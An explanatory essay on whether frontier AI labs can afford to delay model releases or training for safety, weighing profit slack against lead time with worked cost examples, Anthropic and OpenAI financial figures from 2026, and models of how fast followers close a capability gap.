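# Profit slack and lead time: when an AI lab can afford to delay a release for safety

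## What it takes for an AI lab to wait

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Sometimes a lab has a reason to move more slowly than it could. Its testers may have found that a new model is good at writing malicious code, or its security team may doubt that it can prevent theft of the model's files. Waiting gives the staff time to fix the problem, but the company loses sales and its competitors keep working in the meantime.

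One view is that only a rich lab with a comfortable technical lead can delay a release for safety. A further claim is that no lead is comfortable when free, downloadable models arrive a few months behind the best commercial ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He imagined that the controls for a very advanced AI need six months of extra work after everything else is finished. In a tight race, the team that does this work may lose its lead to a less careful one. A frontrunner with a large lead might have "enough slack" to accept safety measures that make its system slower or weaker. Bostrom's slack was a margin in technology or computing power, and money played little part in it. Whether money and a lead can substitute for each other is a separate question.

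### From pretraining to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, they give the model a broad base of knowledge by feeding it very large amounts of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The last three stages are integration into a product (a chat window, content filters, web access), deployment, and monitoring of the model in use.

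Outside experts often test a model before its release. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation from developers' own documents, OpenAI began recruiting such experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its March 2023 launch. Outside testing of GPT-4o began roughly two and a half months before its May 2024 release. Some waiting is therefore routine, and a safety delay is time added to that. Outsiders have trouble detecting the added time unless the lab tells them when it would otherwise have released the model.

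A lab can deploy a model internally, for its own use, including research on the next model, or externally, to customers or the public. The essay *Staged release* uses "release" only for external deployment. The difference also matters in law. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

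A lab can insert a delay at almost any point along this path:

- **Before pretraining.** Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this in an essay passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Postponing or pausing training in this way is a training delay.
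- **During post-training.** OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule a run could stop halfway.
- **Before the model helps to build its successor.** A lab can set a waiting period, a fixed time during which nobody may use a new model to improve later ones.
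- **Before customers get it.** Holding a finished model back from the market is a release delay.

Similarly, labs' own policies distinguish between halting deployment and halting development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, lists the conditions for each separately.

Where the delay falls largely decides what it costs. In a release delay the lab forgoes revenue from the finished model, but its researchers can go on using that model to build the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes the connection directly: what a company deploys internally today determines what it can offer externally tomorrow. So a release delay might leave the lab's technical position almost intact. A training delay works the other way round. Existing products keep selling, while the research that would have kept the lab in front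 stands still. (The two costs do run into each other eventually, since revenue pays for chips and a better model brings in revenue.)

### Slack, lead and gap

Profit slack is the earnings or reserves a firm has beyond what it needs to survive and fund its plans, which its managers can spend as they choose. A lab that loses money every quarter can still have slack if it has enough in the bank or a parent company that will cover the losses, while a very profitable lab can have none if it has already committed all its money to data centres.

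A developer's lead can be measured as a capability gap or as lead time. The capability gap is the difference between two developers at one moment on some scale, such as a set of test scores. Lead time is how long the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. A leader ten points ahead has ten months of lead time if that rival gains one point a month, but only two months if it gains five. People often quote the gap when they need the lead time. In a passage that StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

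A lab can have profit slack without lead time, or the reverse. In each of four hypothetical cases, a lab has just finished a model and its safety team is asking for three more months.

Alder has enough cash to operate for two years, and its nearest rival is nine months from matching its new model. If Alder delays the release by three months, it loses those months' sales of the model but still releases it six months ahead of the rival.

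*Birch* belongs to a very profitable advertising company, so it could easily afford to wait. But two competitors already sell models as good as its new one. If Birch waited, it would release an ordinary product late, and customers who had signed with someone else by then might not come back.

*Cedar* has a nine-month lead, like Alder, and enough cash for ten weeks. Its investors will put in more money once the model is on sale. Nobody would overtake Cedar during the three-month delay, but it would run out of money before the delay ended.

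*Dogwood* is in a five-way tie and has borrowed heavily to pay for its chips. It has neither slack nor lead.

A company needs enough slack to survive the wait and enough lead to still be in front afterwards. If equally capable models are already on sale without the fix that Birch's safety team wants, Birch's restraint protects the public less than Alder's would, regardless of what Birch can afford.

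### The argument and the evidence it needs

The argument that runs from competition to fewer delays has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Delaying a model for safety costs a developer money and position.
2. Only developers with a surplus of both, meaning profit slack and lead time, will bear that cost.
3. Close followers remove the surplus.
4. Therefore close followers reduce safety delays.

A fast follower is a developer that reproduces the leader's capability soon after it appears, usually at lower cost. Many fast followers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. Customers who can run something nearly as good on their own machines have less reason to pay the leader, and other developers can build on the same weights to catch up. No one can recall the weights after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out,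 so a later agreement among labs to slow down would not take such a model out of circulation.

Each step needs a different kind of evidence. Testing the first premise would require revenue and market share figures from before and after a late release, and dated test scores to show whether rivals caught up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. As Anthropic's chief executive, he is in a position to know about both losses, but he is also describing his own company, and he gives no amounts.

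The argument depends most on the second premise, which is also the hardest to check. The direct evidence is the record of labs that waited and labs that rushed, compared with their finances and their lead at the time. Older industries provide more cases, but only by analogy. Race models are game-theoretic models in which developers trade safety against the chance of finishing first. They can establish what follows if labs want and know certain things, but not whether real labs are like that.

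The third premise needs two separate measurements, because a follower might remove the leader's lead time but not its surplus profit, or the reverse. The lag in months between the leader and its followers is evidence of lead time, while prices and sales are evidence of profit. A follower could match the leader's test scores without taking its customers. In slides from January 2017, Bostrom (2017) suggested that the leader might be a couple of years ahead when developers share little, a few months ahead when they share a lot, and not ahead at all in the limit of complete openness. He put question marks after the first two figures. He was also considering openness in general, including published science and algorithms, not just downloadable weights.

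The natural way to test the conclusion is to compare delays before and after followers drew close, though there may be too few recorded delays to compare. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that labs with plenty of slack and lead did wait. If they never did, losing that surplus would not make them wait less. The conclusion could also be true even if the second premise is false. A lab in Birch's position might release early simply because it sees no point in withholding what people can already get elsewhere.

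### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

The word "only" in the second premise makes slack and lead necessary conditions, meaning that a lab lacking either one will not wait. One well-documented case of a lab that waited without a lead would refute the claim about lead, and one of a lab that waited without money to spare would refute the claim about slack. A rich leader that rushed its model out would refute neither claim, since that case bears on whether slack and lead are sufficient to make a lab wait.

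Many people who say that a lab can or cannot "afford" to wait probably mean only that slack and a lead make waiting more likely. Single cases can't settle whether this weaker claim is true, since even if it is, some labs may wait without slack or a lead and others may rush despite having them. Testing it requires comparing rates across many decisions, and only a handful of companies make decisions of this kind. The weaker claim still supports the conclusion that close followers make safety delays rarer or shorter without ending them. It is also possible that one of the two conditions is necessary and the other only helpful.

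Whether a lab can wait depends on how long the delay is and what it is for. Nearly any lab can wait a week, and even Cedar can manage two months. But Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk from superintelligent AI very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. If Lifland is right, a lead of several months could be enough to repair a faulty misuse filter but far too short to address the largest risks.

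### Able and willing

A lab's ability to wait depends on whether it would survive a delay and keep its competitive position, while its willingness depends on what the people in charge choose. Slack and lead directly affect ability. They affect willingness only by reducing the harm a delay would do to the company, and a board can still reject a delay that would do little harm. Amodei lists whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back among the factors that decide whether humans lose control of it. A requirement is a separate route, since a law can stop a lab whose leaders would never have chosen to stop.

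Some researchers who plan for dangerous AI treat willingness to delay and available time as separate inputs. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) ordered his plans by how much political will each needs and how much time each would have for safety work. He envisaged ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secured the time, and two to nine months if a leading company could rely only on its own lead. In a plan further down his list, a small team inside a lab works with limited computing power and hardly any institutional support. A later roadmap for the company-led plan, summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, assumes separately that the leading company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its management is willing to slow down for several months, though it will still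 lean towards pressing on.

People inside the labs often say they are willing to slow down but unable to. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. The signatories wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have considerable influence over how fast their companies move. In a comment beside the statement, Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described unwillingness rather than inability, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

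Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a consensus among AI's builders that no single lab "can afford to pull the brake alone". It compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. But a player in that game is able to cooperate alone, and only does worse than by defecting. For a lab that pauses alone, "cannot afford" could mean anything from bankruptcy to a disappointing year.

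This makes labs' own explanations hard to use as evidence. A company that released early has an incentive to say it had no choice, and its staff may sincerely believe that. The company's actions, judged against its finances and its lead, are better evidence. Alder, for example, would struggle to blame a lack of means if it released its model on the day it was finished. If Dogwood held its model back for three months and survived, then labs had more room to delay under competitive pressure than the signatories supposed.

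## What a delay costs and how a profit cushion can pay for it

A lab that holds back a finished model loses the profit the model would have earned during the delay. This is less than the lost revenue, because the lab saves the cost of the chips and electricity that would have run the model. The loss stops growing when the model goes on sale, but the lab may never recover the money. If the next model still arrives on its original date, the delayed one spends less time as the lab's best product. If the lab delays training instead, the same loss comes later, when the model would have reached customers.

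Chips also cost money even when they sit idle. If a chip has a useful life of five years, two idle months waste a thirtieth of its price. A lab would probably find other work for most of its chips, such as running existing products or small experiments, so the real waste should be smaller. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic blamed its latest quarterly loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year deals. During a delay, a lab could save money by letting some of its short rentals lapse, which it couldn't do with a multi-year contract.

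Losing customers can keep costing a lab money long after a delay ends. A company that has built its software around a rival's model, or signed a year's contract, won't switch back on the day the late model appears. Developers who pay by use can move much faster. According to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of API spending (what developers pay to use models in their own software), while GPT-6, released two months earlier, had taken 23.9% at the same stage. Customers who leave that quickly may also return quickly, which would shorten the loss.

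A delay can make it harder to raise money. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, described OpenAI struggling to close a $20 billion funding round while its sales were flat. A lab with a late model might also have flat sales, and if it then has to sell shares at a low price, the existing owners' stake shrinks permanently. A delay could help or hurt hiring. Some researchers want to work wherever the newest models come out, but Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a practice they considered responsible.

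The safety work takes people away from other projects, and they may not go back when the delay ends. By the time Anthropic announced its November delay, it had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

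### A worked example

A hypothetical lab has revenue of $4 billion a month and keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Its new model would raise revenue by 15%, or $600 million a month. If the lab delays the release by two months, it gives up $1.2 billion in revenue, of which $0.6 billion would have been profit.

Now suppose that a rival uses those two months to bring out a better model, and takes 5% of the lab's existing revenue for a year. That is $200 million a month for twelve months, which comes to $2.4 billion in revenue and $1.2 billion in profit. The delay now costs $1.8 billion in all, and two thirds of that comes from being overtaken. In symbols:

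cost = R × m × (g × t + s × T)

R is monthly revenue, m is the profit margin on extra sales, g is the share by which the new model would raise revenue, and t is the length of the delay in months. The rival takes a share s of revenue for T months. Being overtaken costs more than waiting if s × T is larger than g × t, which in this example means the customers stay away for more than six months.

The lab should count only the customers it loses because of the delay. If the rival would have taken them anyway, s is zero. It is also zero if the lab's lead is long enough that nobody overtakes it while it waits, in which case the delay costs only $0.6 billion. A longer lead can therefore reduce the cost of a delay, and profit slack makes whatever cost remains easier to pay.

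The 50% margin may be too low. A lab that has already paid for its chips can serve more customers at little extra cost, so nearly all the revenue it loses is lost profit. At an 80% margin, the same delay and loss of customers would cost $2.9 billion.

OpenAI's autumn gives a rough comparison for a gain of $600 million a month from one model. Landymore, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company's revenue at the end of November was running at about $50 billion a year, some 20% below what it had hoped for, and that insiders mostly blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. The shortfall is about $1 billion a month. The forecast may have been too hopeful, and Anthropic and Google were competing hard for the same customers, so the figure is more of an upper limit on what one good model is worth to a lab of this size. OpenAI also lost that money without delaying anything. If a few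 more months of work would have produced a model that customers liked better, waiting might have cost less than it seemed to.

### Why a bigger cushion may change nothing

Suppose the invented lab thinks a flaw in its new model could cause an accident, which would result in $60 billion of damages and lost business. The delay costs $1.8 billion, or 3% of that, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the accident by more than three percentage points.

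The lab's reserves, W, do not affect this calculation. If the lab waits, it has W minus $1.8 billion. If it releases at once, it has W minus the extra accident losses it should expect. W cancels out, so a lab with $200 billion in the bank should make the same choice as one with $100 billion. A firm that cares only about expected profit never "spends" its cushion on safety, because it waits only when the delay costs less than the accident losses it expects to avoid.

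That result assumes that the lab can survive the delay, that its managers care only about profit, and that it would have to pay for the accident in full. Slack can matter if any of these assumptions is false.

**Survival and financing.** Cedar, the hypothetical lab with ten weeks of cash, could not survive a three-month delay, however valuable the delay was. Outsiders can't easily tell a lab that is holding back a good model from a lab whose model doesn't work, since both would give the same explanation, so a lender might not cover the gap even though in theory it should. A lab with enough money of its own doesn't have to persuade a lender. Slack is therefore necessary, but only until the lab can cover the delay. Another $50 billion beyond that would not affect whether it survives.

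**Managers' discretion.** Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom must get enough to stay. Organisational slack is whatever the firm has left beyond what it takes to keep them. It builds up in good times and goes into higher pay, bigger departments, and projects with strong internal support that managers would reject if money were short. Slack could also pay for the three more months a safety team wants before a release.

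The economist Michael Jensen was much less hopeful about what managers do with spare money. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), he defined free cash flow as the cash left over after a firm has funded every project that is worth more than it costs. He thought managers tended to waste it on growth. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, for example, oil companies spent much of their extra cash on exploration and on buying unrelated businesses, with poor returns. On Jensen's view, a rich lab may well spend its spare cash on more chips rather than on delaying a release. He saw debt as a remedy, because a firm that owes interest has less cash to waste. Long-term contracts for computing power also reduce a lab's spare cash, but they commit that money to growth.

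**More to lose.** A company can't lose more than it has. If a lab worth $10 billion causes a $60 billion accident, it goes bankrupt and other people bear the remaining $50 billion. Lowering the probability of the accident by three percentage points is worth only $0.3 billion to the lab's owners, so they would not pay $1.8 billion for it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. A richer lab has more reason to be careful even if it cares only about profit, and its expected future profits count as much as its cash. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and even the richest lab would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster of that size.

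### What Anthropic and OpenAI have to spend

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its figures below come from its amended prospectus, as Nolan and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported them. OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from unnamed insiders. Its figures come from Landymore, 虎嗅网 and Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

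| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion a year, at the rate of late November |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.57 billion in the third quarter | Loss of $13.5 billion in the latest reported quarter |
| Cash | $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line | Expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 |
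| Spending commitments | About $895 billion | $750 billion in computing through 2030 |

Anthropic's revenue figure is what it took in over three months, while OpenAI's is partly a projection from customers' recent usage.

Anthropic's small loss followed its first operating profit, $974 million in the second quarter. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and pay in stock, the company's operating margin was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before. The donation programme is a good example of the discretion Cyert and March had in mind, though one could also see it as a form of pay. On paper, it cost more in a single quarter than the invented lab lost from delaying for two months and losing some of its customers for a year.

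Falling prices are one threat to the profit cushion. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that cheaper rivals may have prompted them. Competition from open-weight models would add to the pressure on prices.

For now, Anthropic's cash reserves are very large. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. In the first half of 2026, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the share sale then raised another $81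 billion, although under the prospectus existing shareholders could sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

Nobody has published an estimate of what Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks cost the company. If we apply the invented example's assumptions to Anthropic's real revenue of about $5.7 billion a month, a six-week delay would cost roughly $0.6 billion, or $2.3 billion if a rival also took 5% of Anthropic's revenue for a year. The larger sum is less than 2% of the cash and credit Anthropic had in September.

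But profit slack is what remains after a firm has funded its plans, and Anthropic's available money covers about a sixth of its spending commitments. The rest has to come from future sales or new investors, and Williams estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Third-quarter sales amount to an annual rate of about $68 billion. Anthropic therefore has plenty of slack for a delay of some months, but little or none for a slowdown of several years that stopped its revenue from growing, unless it could get out of its contracts.

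OpenAI has no profit slack as defined here. It spends about $3.75 billion more each month than it takes in, and 虎嗅网 reports that its cash use this year is 80% above the forecast from the start of the year. The company cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by 6 November it had raised only about $11 billion. It also hopes to go public in the first half of 2027.

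Waiting wouldn't necessarily bankrupt OpenAI. The invented lab is about OpenAI's size, and the $0.6 billion that lab loses in two months would add only 8% to the cash OpenAI already burns in that time. The bigger danger is that investors would see the delay as a sign of weakness just when OpenAI needs them. Unlike Anthropic's for now, OpenAI's ability to wait depends on what other people believe about it.

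### Who decides how Anthropic spends it

Ordinary shareholders have very little say in how Anthropic is run. The cover pages of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe the structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither the trust's stock nor the founders' special share carries any claim on profits.

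An investor who wants Anthropic to release its models faster therefore can't vote out the board or organise a hostile takeover. Jensen saw takeovers as one of the main checks on managers who spend a firm's surplus as they please. Anthropic's founders have removed that check, so they are as free to spend the surplus on growth as on safety.

The trust could in principle insist on a delay by replacing directors who refuse one. Mowshowitz doubts that it would restrain the company much. He reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust looks to him like a competent governance body with no particular focus on AI safety. He also noted that the business plan relies on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless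 the whole industry did. Within five weeks, Anthropic postponed pretraining without waiting for other labs, so he was wrong at least about short delays.

### The share price after the delay

Anthropic announced its delay on Monday 30 November 2026, shortly before trading opened in New York. Its shares opened roughly 7% higher, as Nolan reported, and closed up 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45% that day. The shares had fallen as low as $73.85 the week before, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), below the $83 at which the company first sold them.

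Investors evidently did not punish the delay, but the rise in the share price is poor evidence of what the delay cost. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, and Monday's gain added more than $250 billion. A cost of $2 or $3 billion would be under 0.2% of the company's value, too little to detect in a stock that moves by 10% in a day. The price had also jumped by more than 10% on Friday, before the announcement. Over the weekend, rumours spread in the industry that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI. The company did not confirm them and some experts were sceptical, but the rumours may have convinced some buyers that it had a very strong model.

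Anthropic's shares rose to a high of $124.17 on 4 December, then fell to $114.44 the same morning, according to the Chinese news bulletin *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* from 钛媒体. The bulletin also reports that Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December. Funds that track the index will then have to buy the stock, which could explain some of the later rise.

Whatever caused the higher share price, it lets Anthropic pay staff in shares, or sell new ones, on better terms than in the week before the announcement. At least in the first few days, the delay did not make it harder for Anthropic to raise money.

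## How a capability lead turns into waiting time

A lab with enough money can survive a delay, but a rival may still overtake it. How long the lab can wait before being overtaken depends on how far behind the rival is and how fast the rival is improving. Outsiders rarely know either with much precision.

### From points to months

Most comparisons between labs start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark covers only a few skills, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the successive record holders and found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that month, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this feature had improved by only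 6 points a year.

Lead time is the capability gap divided by the rival's rate of progress. A 5-point gap gives 4.3 months of lead time against a rival that gains 14 points a year, and 10 months against one that gains 6.

Another method measures how long before the follower released its best model the leader first released one that good. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, on 16 July 2026. The first American model to score that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 4.4 months earlier, on 5 March. The two methods agree in this case, because the best American score in July was just over 5 points higher, which also corresponds to 4.4 months. They can easily disagree, because the lag in release dates reflects how fast the leader moved in the past, whereas lead time depends on how fast the follower will move from now on.

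### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174 on the index, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that 5-point gap equals roughly four months of progress. If that were Anthropic's lead time, the company could have gone until March without improving on its score and not fallen behind.

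In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which came out eight days after the release, Hong (2026) reported a near tie at the top of Epoch's index between Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI can't have done four months of research in eight days, so it must already have had GPT-6.2 Astra well under way while people were comparing Fable 5.2 with the older model. The arithmetic was correct, but it depended on OpenAI being at 169 on the day of Anthropic's release. If OpenAI's unreleased model was already close to 174, Anthropic's actual lead was close to zero.

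Public scores rise in jumps even if the research behind them advances smoothly. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September. Gemini 4 Argon, which went to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. That nine-point gain in about six weeks equals almost eight months of progress at the usual rate. A public lead can also be brief. Google took the record twice in 2025, and OpenAI took it back after 16 days and then after 23 days.

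The scores are also estimates, and Epoch revises them. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when Lee wrote *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by late October. A 3-point revision corresponds to two and a half months of lead time. Epoch can be more confident about which model is ahead than about how far ahead it is. Under its newer statistical method, GPT-6 Astra has a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scores about 3 points lower.

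A lab's lead on the overall index may not hold in the field that worries its safety team. A lab that delays a model because it is too good at hacking needs to know how far ahead it is in hacking. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra held the record in mathematics but was 3 points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work but judged it bad at software engineering.

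The speed of 14 points a year is uncertain too. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that for much of the period the industry's trend was really OpenAI's. Progress at Anthropic sped up only in late 2025, and on this reading it is now faster than at OpenAI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If OpenAI doubled its speed to 28 points a year, a 5-point gap would be worth only about two months. Epoch AI compared four measures of progress, found no acceleration in one of them, and could not settle on a precise growth rate.

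### When the leader stops

Dividing the gap by the rival's speed assumes that the speed stays the same. But part of a follower's progress comes from copying, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower in which the gap changes each month by

ν − a − δG

*G* is the capability gap. The leader gains *ν* points a month, and the follower gains *a* points a month through its own research. Each month the follower also closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion.

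Followers learn from published papers which experiments to skip, and even without a paper, a working product shows them that an approach can succeed. They can also train their own model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation), which is usually much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. Staff who change employers bring knowledge that nobody wrote down. None of these channels can take a follower past the leader, so the diffusion of knowledge stops once the gap closes.

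The spread of reasoning models may be an example. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024, with a score of 133.1. Less than a month later, its reasoning model R1 scored 139.7, higher than both models OpenAI had introduced the technique with in September. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, which presumably saved DeepSeek a lot of searching. R1 was still behind OpenAI's latest model at the time, which scored 142.7.

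Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead. The follower gains 8 points a year from its own research, so a is 0.67 a month. It also closes a tenth of the gap each month through diffusion, so δ is 0.1 and it gains another 0.5 points in the first month. At that rate, the follower gains 14 points a year in total. If the leader also gains 14 points a year, the gap stays at 5.

If the leader halts, ν is zero and the follower catches up after

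T\* = ln(1 + δG₀ ÷ a) ÷ δ

months, where G₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt and ln is the natural logarithm. In this case T\* is ln(1.75) ÷ 0.1, or 5.6 months. Simple division gave 4.3. The gap is 3.9 points after one month, 2.0 after three and 0.4 after five.

A leader that slows down without stopping moves towards a stationary gap, at which its own progress just balances the follower's:

G\* = (ν − a) ÷ δ

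If the leader slows from 14 points a year to 10.4, the gap shrinks towards 2 points, but the leader stays ahead. With a gap that small, it could halt completely for only 2.6 months before the follower drew level. Slowing down by about a quarter therefore cuts the time it could pause in a later emergency by more than half. If the leader drops below 8 points a year, the follower eventually overtakes it through its own research alone.

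Gan's main example gives the leader more time: a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. But Gan took the six and twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and calculated the diffusion share from them, so the twelve months are an assumption rather than a finding. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't need to copy it, the same six-month lag gives the leader only 4.4 months. A leader that halts therefore gets extra time mainly against rivals that depend on imitating it. Anthropic and OpenAI are probably closer to the case of equal computing power than to the main example.

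The time a lead provides can also shrink as labs add computing power. Gan considers a pause in which both sides stop improving their models but keep adding chips. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that secretly resumed work after two years would need 5.7 months to catch up, down from twelve at the start.

A leading lab can gain waiting time without faster research if it slows diffusion to its rivals, for instance by making its models harder to steal or distil. In Gan's example, halving the rate of diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

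### Holding back a model or stopping the next one

In Gan's terms, a training delay lowers ν, while a release delay may not change it, because the lab can still use the finished model. Before Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on sale, the model had helped the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

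Suppose the hypothetical leader has just finished a model that scores 174. Its current product and its rival's best model both score 169. Three months later, the two kinds of delay leave it in quite different positions:

| Index points after three months | Release delay | Training delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's best product on sale | 169 | 174 |
| Lab's best internal model | 177.5 | 174 |
| Rival's best model | 172.5 | 172 |
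| Lab's technical lead | 5 | 2 |

The release delay leaves the technical lead intact, but the lab spends three months selling a product that is falling behind. When the new model goes on sale, it is 1.5 points ahead of the rival instead of 5. With the training delay, the lab sells the best model on the market throughout but gives up 3 points of its 5-point technical lead.

These figures assume that the rival learns as much from an unreleased model as from a public one, and sells each improvement at once. In practice, outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, so delaying a release might even lengthen the technical lead. But the delay also loses revenue that would have paid for chips, which could shorten the lead. Waiting reduces progress only by the amount the new model would have added.

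A lab therefore needs mainly profit slack to delay a release and mainly lead time to delay training. Cedar has a long lead but little cash, so it could sell its finished model and postpone training the next one, though this would not fix any flaw in the model it was selling. Birch has plenty of money but no lead, so it could pay for a release delay more easily than it could recover from a training delay.

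### Models nobody outside has seen

A lab knows its own unreleased models, but not its rivals'. It may wait because it thinks it has a four-month lead when it has none, or rush because it wrongly suspects a hidden competitor. Delaying a release adds to the uncertainty, since a lab that holds back its best model looks weaker to rivals than it is. Game theorists have studied how this uncertainty changes the risks that competitors take.

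Outside inspection helps less than one might hope. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is reasonable, because the details that would prove a lead could also help a rival close it, but the redactions prevent the public from checking how far ahead Anthropic is. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

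Better tests would solve only part of the problem, and testing is getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in models that anyone can use.

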